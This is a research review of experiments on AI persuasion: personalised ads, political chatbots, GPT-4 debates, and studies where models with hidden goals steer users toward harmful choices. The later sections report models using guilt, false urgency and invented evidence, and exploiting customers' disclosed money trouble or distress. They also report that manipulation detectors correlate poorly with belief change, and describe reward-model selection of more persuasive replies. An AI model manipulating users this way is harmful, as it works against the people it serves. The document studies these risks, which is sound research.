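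In a survey experiment, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism, the tendency to worry. Each of the 400 participants rated one advertisement, written by either the model or a human. Among those who saw the model's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 on average, and the others rated it 3.71. Purchase intention showed a similar gap. The model's neuroticism advertisement did not appeal more to people high in neuroticism, whose purchase intention was, if anything, lower than other people's.

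This comparison is between two kinds of people reading the same text. Open-minded people might like any new phone more, so the gap of 0.43 may have little to do with the wording. The comparison also didn't include a generic advertisement. In the paper's second experiment, 800 people chose between untailored human-made and AI-made advertisements built on general principles such as expert authority, and 59% preferred the AI's.

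Political advertising has attracted most of the concern, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that boasted of swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities before it closed in 2018. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024) found that political advertisements tailored to people's personalities were more effective than untailored ones, and showed that a language model could produce the tailored versions automatically. Warnings may not protect people, since *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three studies that tailored advertisements kept an advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the tailoring.

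### Personalised messages against generic ones

Comparing a personalised message with a generic one gives a better estimate of what personalisation adds. The third campaign in the 2017 work made this comparison, advertising a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. Some people saw the company's usual text about intense action, and others saw a new text that offered a way to wind down after a hard day. The game was installed by 0.32% of those who saw the usual text and 0.37% of those who saw the new one, a difference of 0.05 percentage points, or one more installation for every 2,000 people. The new text may have done better partly because it was better for everyone, though the researchers report evidence that this was not the whole explanation. The delivery objection also applies here.

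Matz, Teeny and colleagues ran seven sub-studies of messages written by OpenAI's GPT models, with 1,788 people in all, but only the last included generic advertisements. For that one, they invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured months before and picked out each person's most unusual trait. The model then wrote advertisements to suit that trait for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, as well as generic advertisements for both products.

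People who first saw a personalised Rome advertisement rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, neither measure differed significantly. This may be because a trip can be tailored in more ways than a shoe, for example by offering museums to one person and nightclubs to another. A simpler explanation could be the amount of detail, since the paper's sample personalised advertisements for Rome are noticeably longer and more detailed than the generic one. The experiment can't separate the effect of fitting the advertisement to the person from the effect of extra detail, because no group received somebody else's personalised advertisement.

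The researchers originally planned to use each person's full profile. When they tried this, the model wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of a message for someone with all of them, so they used only one trait.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger test, using political messages, and found no clear gain from tailoring. GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues for 8,587 people, tailoring some of them to the demographics and political views that participants had reported. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Using more details, or different ones, did not change the result. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from tailoring, but the untailored messages were clearly persuasive.

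### Donation appeals that fit the wrong person

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, compared messages tailored to the reader with generic and mismatched ones. Participants in two experiments (658 and 642 people) read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set included a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

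In both experiments, the model's posts raised more money than those by the human writers, none of whom were professional fundraisers. The difference was 1.5 percentage points of the bonus in Study 1 and 2.8 in Study 2. The human writers in Study 1 were 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In Study 2 they were 164 ordinary Americans who wrote personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes.

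Personalised posts raised significantly more than generic ones only in Study 2. Caffier and colleagues attribute this to a better fit, since writers in Study 1 had to address groups they didn't belong to. That can explain only the result for human-written posts, because Study 2 reused the model's posts from Study 1. Yet the model's personalised posts also came closer to a significant advantage in Study 2 (p = 0.059, against 0.765 in Study 1). A simpler possibility is that personalisation has a small benefit that reached significance in only one of the studies by chance. In Study 2 the benefit was 2.6 points of the bonus, or about a quarter of a cent.

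The results of Study 2 show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Version of the post | Share of bonus received, all posts | Rated persuasiveness, GPT-4.5 posts (1 to 7) | Likes minus dislikes, GPT-4.5 posts (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 13.7% | 4.93 | 0.68 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 | 0.65 |
| Falsely personalised | 11.0% | 4.55 | 0.46 |

Matched posts were rated 0.38 points more persuasive than mismatched ones. Without the generic posts for comparison, this would have looked like a benefit of matching, but the whole difference came from mismatching making posts less persuasive. Caffier and colleagues suggest that readers who notice a message is meant for someone else find it less relevant than a neutral one. Mismatching did not clearly make human posts less persuasive. In following its instructions, the model may have tailored its posts more conspicuously than the human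 writers did, which would make its mistakes easier to notice.

The harm from a wrong inference depends on whether the charity wants high ratings or donations. In these figures, a correct guess doesn't raise ratings and a wrong one lowers them by 0.39 points, so a charity that wants high ratings should send everyone the generic post. For donations, a correct guess gains 2.6 points and a wrong one loses 0.1, so guessing would help even if it were usually wrong. However, the donation figures also include human posts and are too imprecise to justify relying on guesses that are usually wrong. Caffier and colleagues recommend generic appeals whenever the data about recipients are unreliable. But their false profiles were usually wrong about every trait at once, whereas a real system might get the man's age and politics right and only his religion wrong, which would probably do less harm.

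### Whether ratings predict behaviour

Writers rank fairly similarly whether they are judged by readers' ratings or by readers' behaviour. In the donation experiments, GPT-4.5's posts got higher ratings, more likes and more money than the human writers' posts. The link was weaker for individual readers, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 between how persuasive they found a post and how much they gave to it.

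The effect of personalisation often depends on what is measured. In Study 2, it raised donations but not the ratings of the model's posts. In the 2017 beauty campaign, matching raised purchases by about half but had no effect on clicks, so a retailer that judged its advertisements by clicks would have concluded that personality was irrelevant. By contrast, in one of the 2024 experiments by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 320 people each saw one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. Matching improved the ratings of both but did not measurably change how much people said they would pay or donate, and nobody had to hand over any money.

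## Conversations that adapt to the person

People state their objections during a conversation, so even a chatbot with no stored data can tailor its replies to those objections. In experiments on conversation, the unpersonalised chatbot therefore lacks only the information a company might have had about the person beforehand.

This makes a stored profile less useful, and the rough formula for tailoring gives an idea of how much. Suppose that predictions from a profile alone have a correlation of 0.3 with people's real responses, that predictions from the conversation alone have a correlation of 0.4, and that the two kinds of information don't overlap. Together they reach √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. With ten replies to choose from and a spread of 1 point, the profile adds 0.46 points for a system that has no other information, but only 0.15 points for one that also has the conversation. These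 inputs are invented. In practice the profile would add even less, because people bring up their own circumstances and the two sources would overlap. A profile can still supply what people leave out, such as a debt they are ashamed of or their reaction to a similar argument last year.

### A conversation against a 200-word message

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of persuasive conversation so far. In three UK experiments, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

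Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomized which model each person talked to, whether it had personal data, and which of eight persuasive strategies it followed. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

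Some participants read a 200-word message by the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. Conversations were therefore about 50% more persuasive than messages, although with GPT-4o this advantage had almost disappeared a month later.

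Adaptation is only one possible reason for the lead. A nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, GPT-4o's conversations would have needed about ten more claims than its message to account for the whole lead, but the average across all conversations in the three experiments was only 5.6 claims. The number of claims therefore probably explains only part of the lead. A better test would have some people read a conversation that the model had held with somebody else, which would keep the length and the arguments but remove the adaptation to the reader.

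One of the eight strategies, deep canvassing, had the model draw out the person's views before arguing. It did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, perhaps because the questions used up turns that could have held arguments. This suggests that the main advantage of conversation is not that people reveal their objections.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues did not find that conversation helps. Their samples were smaller, so they could easily have missed a three-point lead. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a chatbot will always outperform a leaflet.

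### Three ways of using personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested three methods of personalisation. The simplest, used in the first experiment, added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.

In the second experiment, the researchers used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, in this case persuasive conversations from the first experiment. About half of the conversations came with data about the person, including their rating and explanation, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important the issue was to them.

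The remaining method, used in the second and third experiments, relied on a reward model. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the participant the one that the reward model predicted would have the largest effect. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the reward model could also use their personal data. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, so for this half the method combined personal data with pooled data.

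Personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points on average across all methods and experiments (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The same systems without personal data moved opinion by 8.5 points, so the data made them about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points, and one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version of about the same size.

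Only a very large experiment can detect a gain of 0.43 points. Suppose the initial ratings leave an unexplained spread of 15 points, as in the earlier example about testing two openings, and half of the participants get a personalised conversation. The experiment needs about 38,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With a few hundred people, the estimate will depend mostly on chance, so some experiments will report large benefits and others will report harm.

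Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ little in how they respond to political arguments, which means that σ is small in the rough formula. But the gain depends on r multiplied by σ, so a low r would produce the same result. People may respond differently in ways that a party label and a few survey answers don't predict.

The methods also had limitations that a company could avoid. Most people would have told the chatbot the rating and the explanation anyway. The reward model chose between replies that the chatbot had written under one strategy, so it could pick a better wording for someone but could not switch from statistics to a personal story. Hackenburg and colleagues expect a reward model to do better if it could also choose between strategies.

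### The debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much larger number in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for short online debates about 30 propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant was randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, with four minutes for an opening and three each for a rebuttal and a conclusion. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information astutely to craft more convincing arguments.

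Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues measured how much each kind of opponent raised the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate. The figures below are relative to a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Had personal data | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
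|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | (baseline) | |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the baseline. The 81.2% rise compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with the effect of supplying the data. It doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 with personal data shifted towards their opponent by an average of 0.36 points more on the five-point scale than people in debates between two humans without data.

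The added effect of personalisation is the difference between the two GPT-4 rows. Having the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The original article reported P = 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version. That P-value resulted from a calculation error, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the conclusion in September 2026. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 any additional advantage.

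The corrected result is not evidence that the data were useless. Each GPT-4 version took part in only 150 debates. The width of the interval implies that the data would have had to raise the odds by at least about 84% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It would probably have missed a benefit half that size.

Humans did no better when they had the data, but they had to read the profile and think of a use for it within a time limit. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. It argued in much the same style with and without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues. On the topics about which people held the strongest opinions, GPT-4's advantage over humans was no longer statistically significant.

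The format also affects how to interpret the results. With every kind of opponent except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue for. People often persuade themselves when they have to defend a position. Part of personalised GPT-4's effect was therefore to cancel a shift that the experiment had created. That shift would not occur when someone asks an assistant about a loan.

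### How both results can be right

The two studies hardly conflict when both are used to compare AI with and without personal data. Salvi and colleagues' interval for the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data runs from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds, which easily includes a gain as small as the one in the British experiments. The results look further apart than they are because the studies use different scales, and an odds ratio on a five-point scale can't be converted directly into average points out of 100.

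Personal data may also actually have been more useful in the debates. Participants randomly assigned to defend school uniforms would do so whatever they thought of them, so GPT-4 could infer little about their real opinions from what they wrote. Their age and politics were the best clues it had. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people discussed their own views, and the chatbot could respond to those directly.

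The studies also differ in how much the AI could say. Salvi and colleagues allowed GPT-4 only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. When there is room for only one point, it matters a great deal that the point suits the person. A chatbot with seven turns can try several arguments and return to whichever one seemed to work, so a poor first choice matters less. Stored data may therefore help most with short messages, such as notifications, and least with long conversations, though neither study tested this directly.

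Both studies recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, but one covered 30 propositions with American participants and the other covered more than 700 issues with British participants. Because the second study covered a wider range of issues, its smaller estimate is the better guide to what basic survey data add to a political conversation on average. It is a weaker guide to any particular issue, where the gain could be larger or zero.

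### Tailored examples that weakened the argument

The lack of an unpersonalised comparison has already misled researchers once. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their answers to participants' stated preferences. After three experiments, an analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and there was no significant difference. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, personalised conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but there were no unpersonalised conversations to compare them with.

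Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved of this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

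The assistant gave everyone the same prewritten arguments. For half of the participants, it explained these arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. Within each half, its tone was either neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis). Each of the four versions had about 100 participants.

The neutral assistant without tailoring reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailored examples alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective, and so did warmth alone. An assistant with both was 3.6 points less effective than the neutral, untailored one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a formal one. They also note that the tailored answers were about 21 words longer and the extra words were not about the budget, which may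 have diluted the argument. When they adjusted for length and readability, neither tailoring nor warmth had a significant effect on its own, although the two still interacted.

The 7-point loss is probably an overestimate. The experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 9.5 points or larger, and when a small experiment finds a significant effect, its estimate is usually larger than the true effect. The interval for tailoring alone runs from a loss of about half a point to one of 13 points. The researchers had also told participants that the assistant would use their occupation and hobbies, and people who notice that a message is tailored to them may suspect that someone wants to persuade them. A company that tailored its answers without saying so might avoid this loss.

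Participants' decisions changed more than these differences in confidence would suggest. Although the assistant never recommended rejecting the budget, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved it rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. The differences between versions were within the range of chance. Even the plain assistant, without information about participants, changed the decisions of more than half of this group. However, participants had nothing at stake and no knowledge of their own to weigh against what the assistant told them.

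This experiment tailored the presentation but not the substance. An assistant that compares a budget to a water butt for a keen gardener is still not using an argument that matters more to gardeners. The formula for tailoring describes choosing different reasons for different people, which is also closer to what Salvi and colleagues suspect GPT-4 of doing.

### Private histories, personal decisions and known weaknesses

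None of these systems had much information about the people they talked to. The fullest profile, in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, consisted of an opinion rating, a written explanation and nine survey answers, all of which participants supplied for the study. A year of messages to an assistant contains things no survey asks about, such as a brother's refusal to lend money, and shows how the person responded to earlier advice. A model might predict much more from such a record than from a survey, but only if it can find the relevant parts. Long chat histories only slightly improved the predictions by Park and colleagues described earlier.

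The experiments also dealt mostly with opinions about public policy, which people can change without consequences for themselves, and the flood budget was for a fictional city. A man deciding whether to borrow £4,000 knows more about his finances than the assistant does and will have to repay the money, so he may be harder to persuade. But the best argument for him depends on his payday, his debts and his family, whereas the best argument about school uniforms is probably much the same for everyone. Responses to personal advice may therefore vary more between people than responses to political arguments do, so personalising the advice could have a larger effect.

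The models used data such as age, political party and hobbies in ordinary arguments. The researchers did not identify a particular person's weakness and tell a model to exploit it. An average could also hide this kind of influence. If exploiting people's weaknesses moved one person in fifty by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, almost exactly the gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

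## Manipulative tactics compared with plain argument

A company that knows a borrower is ashamed of his overdraft could have its AI assistant exploit that shame or make the best honest case for a loan. Exploiting the shame benefits the company only if it persuades more people than the honest case would. Testing this requires two versions of a system that promote the same choice, one with manipulative tactics and one without. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this design in nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro.

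### What telling a model to manipulate added

The 10,101 participants lived in the US (3,749), the UK (3,590) and India (2,762), and each country had one experiment in each of three domains. In the public policy experiments, people considered a national proposal. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two fictional supplements, for example a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't.

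About a third of the participants talked to a model that was told to pursue a covert goal, such as favouring the risky fund, with manipulative tactics like guilt or false urgency. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to use such tactics, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest read information cards slanted towards one option.

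Participants rated their opinion before and after, then could back it with money by donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, investing a bonus, or exchanging some of it for a trial of the supplement. They learned afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

In the table, people who "changed sides" started out against the option that the model or cards promoted. People who "firmed up" started out neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

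| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: firmed up | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: firmed up | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: firmed up | 59% | 50% | 58% |
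| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Talking to either version of the model had large effects in finance, smaller ones in policy and hardly any in health, where the cards were unusually convincing. The money outcomes changed less than opinions. In finance, people could invest the bonus only in the split they had just chosen, whichever fund it favoured, so that outcome reflects their confidence in the decision more than whether they followed the model.

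The instruction to manipulate made much less difference than the conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions on twelve outcomes, the nine above and three that cost no money, such as signing a petition. The difference was statistically significant only for firming up in finance and for both opinion outcomes in health. None of the differences in behaviour was significant. But the manipulative version scored higher on all twelve outcomes, which suggests a slight advantage that the experiments were too small to confirm. For changing sides on policy, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10.

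The largest gap, 14 points for changing sides in health, may have arisen because the manipulative version was less dull to talk to, rather than because of its manipulative tactics. Participants rated the covert-goal version's knowledge of health at only 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version and more than 4 for both versions in finance. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to the supplied information on health, which would make for a dull conversation.

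Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, but less likely to strengthen their opinions. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy views and to donate. But these comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they show how readily people in each country changed their minds or spent their bonus, not how much the AI's influence differed between countries.

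### How often tactics appear and how well they work

In the DeepMind policy experiments, a second language model checked every reply for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies by the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies by the version with only a covert goal. Despite this difference, the manipulative version was not measurably more persuasive on policy.

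Both versions used some manipulation, and the manipulative version used only a little more. Tactics were detected in about 30% of its replies, or about 1.5 replies in a five-reply conversation, compared with about 0.4 for the other version. A model that applied pressure in every reply might have a different effect.

People were less likely to change their opinions when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned another group or cast doubt on institutions and other people around them. No tactic was significantly correlated with behaviour. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear put people off, because the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

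Errors in the counts could also hide a real relationship. The second model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports similar trouble. Two of its researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance.

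*The Hidden Puppet Master*, also from March 2026, tested whether detecting manipulation predicts changes in belief. In its experiment, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as careers, money and relationships. Some versions of the model had a hidden harmful goal, such as encouraging overwork or unnecessary spending. None of the existing detection methods it tested correlated well with how much people's beliefs changed.

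Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict a person's final rating directly from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this correlation may arise simply because both changes are measured from the same initial rating. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference for most models.

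Personal data didn't measurably help the manipulator either. When pursuing the harmful goal, GPT-4o moved beliefs by 10.4 points on a 100-point scale with the person's profile and 9.7 points without it. The profile could plausibly have changed that shift by anything from a 4-point decrease to a 5-point increase, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

### Hidden goals with and without a list of tactics

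*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied choices where one option was clearly best for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones included buying a fitness tracker on a budget. One tracker met the buyer's needs, and the others were a likely scam, an overpriced model and a cheap one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. The emotional situations included a conflict with a close friend, and the harmful options were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

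Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o:

- The neutral agent had instructions to help the user without bias.
- The manipulative agent had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. They also told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities.
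- The strategy-equipped agent had the same instructions and a list of eleven tactics from research on manipulation, such as flattery, guilt trips and invented evidence.

All three agents, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test. The experiment therefore can't show whether knowing someone's personality makes manipulation more effective.

| Agent | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: moved towards the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved towards the best option |
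|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for the neutral agent in finance, which would narrow the gap but leave it large. The work has since appeared in a journal under a new title. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), that version reports that a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

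The list of tactics had no measurable added effect, but with about 115 decisions per agent in each domain, the study could easily have missed a benefit of 10 points. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. That doesn't mean plain argument would have worked as well, because the agent without the list was also told to consider people's vulnerabilities and could invent its own tactics. Testing that would require an agent that promotes the same bad fitness tracker using only true and relevant reasons. The study didn't include one, and the neutral agent can't take its place because it steered people towards the best option.

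An agent limited to honest argument would probably do worse at selling an overpriced tracker that exceeds the buyer's budget than it would in the DeepMind experiments. In those experiments, there are honest arguments for both the steady fund and the risky one, so a persuader can do well without tricks. There are few honest reasons to buy the tracker. Manipulation should therefore help a persuader most when the option is bad for the person.

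Heavy-handed tactics may also make people suspicious. In the financial situations, 13% of people who talked to the manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the strategy-equipped one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although chance could explain the difference. Even with its list of strategies, the strategy-equipped agent mostly tried to make people feel good about the harmful option and seldom used guilt or gaslighting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern across models in conversations about controversial topics. The more persuasive models drew more positive reactions, while the less persuasive ones drew more neutral or negative reactions and often hardened people's original views. The more persuasive models may have argued better, so the pattern doesn't prove that being pleasant made them persuasive.

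Telling people how a chatbot may be manipulating them can greatly reduce its influence. In the experiment with the DISARM interface, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. The beliefs of those who saw labels identifying its tactics and possible motives moved 78% less towards that goal than the beliefs of those who saw no labels. Because the labels covered both tactics and motives, the result doesn't show which disclosure protected people. Warnings about tailored political advertisements worked less well in the experiments by Carrella and colleagues. Someone who learns that an adviser may be working against them has a stronger reason to discount its advice than someone who learns only that an advertisement suits their personality.

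### Using weaknesses that people disclose

None of these experiments isolated the use of a known weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models in 540 invented customer-service situations to see whether they would try to exploit one. In one situation, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the smaller amount.

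The researchers tested whether models specifically target weaknesses by comparing each such message with one that stated the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. They measured how much more a sales goal increased a model's use of the customer's disclosure to push the product when the disclosure revealed a weakness. Across the nine open-source models, this extra increase was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 for those short of money. For the newest Gemini model in the test, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. It made no overall difference when customers said they had nobody to talk to, and the increase was slightly smaller for customers who admitted knowing little about the subject than for those who claimed to know a lot.

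Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or money trouble, although the basic sales instruction mentioned neither. They usually adapted the tactic to the weakness, promising relief to anxious customers and presenting costs as savings to those short of money. But GPT-6.1-sol rarely promoted the sales goal, and GPT-5.4-mini used customers' money trouble against them less often than it used their statements that money was no issue. A capable model given a goal therefore does not inevitably exploit weaknesses.

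Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, and no real customers took part. They found that models will use a disclosed weakness, but they did not test whether doing so sells more vouchers than an ordinary sales pitch.

### Whether the experiments could have found a large effect

This evidence may mean that argument accounts for most of the persuasion and manipulation adds little. The DeepMind results support this best, because the version with only a covert goal achieved most of the manipulative version's effect in finance and policy. It also fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that persuasion increased with the number of checkable claims. But the covert-goal version sometimes used manipulative tactics too, so even the DeepMind comparison doesn't show how persuasive a model would be without them.

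Alternatively, ethical limits may have kept researchers away from the people and situations where manipulation would matter most. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness and had participants act out someone else's problem. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided high-stakes harms, and its researchers warn that they may have underestimated manipulation as a result. In the DeepMind experiments, participants risked a few pounds or dollars at most. King (2026) writes in DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that laboratory results don't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The company is still working out how to ethically test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

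Even if some vulnerable people took part, a large effect on them might not show up in the averages. If manipulation made 5% of participants 20 percentage points more likely to invest their bonus, the overall share investing would rise by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error for that comparison in the DeepMind finance experiments (about 4 points either way).

The researchers also did not find a reliable way to identify who was vulnerable. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 characteristics in each domain, from age to trust in AI. Two of the 54 results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. One of the two linked low self-esteem to worse financial decisions, which is plausible but needs confirmation. A long record of someone's messages might reveal vulnerable moments that a questionnaire misses.

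High stakes also give people a reason to check the facts and ask someone else, so manipulation is probably most dangerous to people who face a serious decision and can't do either because they are frightened, isolated or short of time. For ordinary adults making minor choices, the evidence favours the first reading, and the gain from manipulation is perhaps a few percentage points. For people in distress, there is little evidence either way, because the experiments that would decide the question would put them at risk.

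## Training a model on records of what changed people's minds

A company can record which conversations changed people's minds and train a model to produce more like them, whether they relied on honest argument or manipulation. It doesn't need to know in advance which works better. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method in their large British experiments on political conversation, and their results are the most direct evidence on what pooled data can add to persuasion.

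### From recorded opinions to a chosen reply

The researchers started with 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and each participant's opinion before and after. They made partial versions of every conversation, containing only the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They then trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, to read a partial conversation and predict how far the participant's opinion would have moved by the end. To keep the model from fitting quirks of the data, they also trained it to predict whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant wrote next, and how the participant later rated the conversation.

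Best-of-N selection means generating N candidate replies at every turn and sending the one that scores best. N was 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. This method doesn't change the chatbot itself. If the loan assistant worked this way, it might draft 12 answers to the man with the broken boiler, some opening with the monthly payment and others with the prospect of a warm house by the weekend. The company would send the draft that looked best based on what earlier borrowers had done.

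A reward model can predict changes in agreement accurately and still be useless for choosing what the chatbot should say. If a participant writes "I'd never thought of that", their agreement will probably rise whatever the chatbot says next, so the model can predict the rise from that remark alone. To choose a reply, it has to predict how the effects of a dozen replies to the same remark would differ, which is harder.

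### How much selection added

The table shows persuasive effects in points on the 100-point opinion scale. The Llama models are open-source models from the second experiment, and the others are commercial models from the third.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
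| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

The reward model added an average of 2.32 points across the open-source conditions (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). With the commercial models, it added 0.80 points in the third experiment and had no measurable effect in the second, for a weighted average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05).

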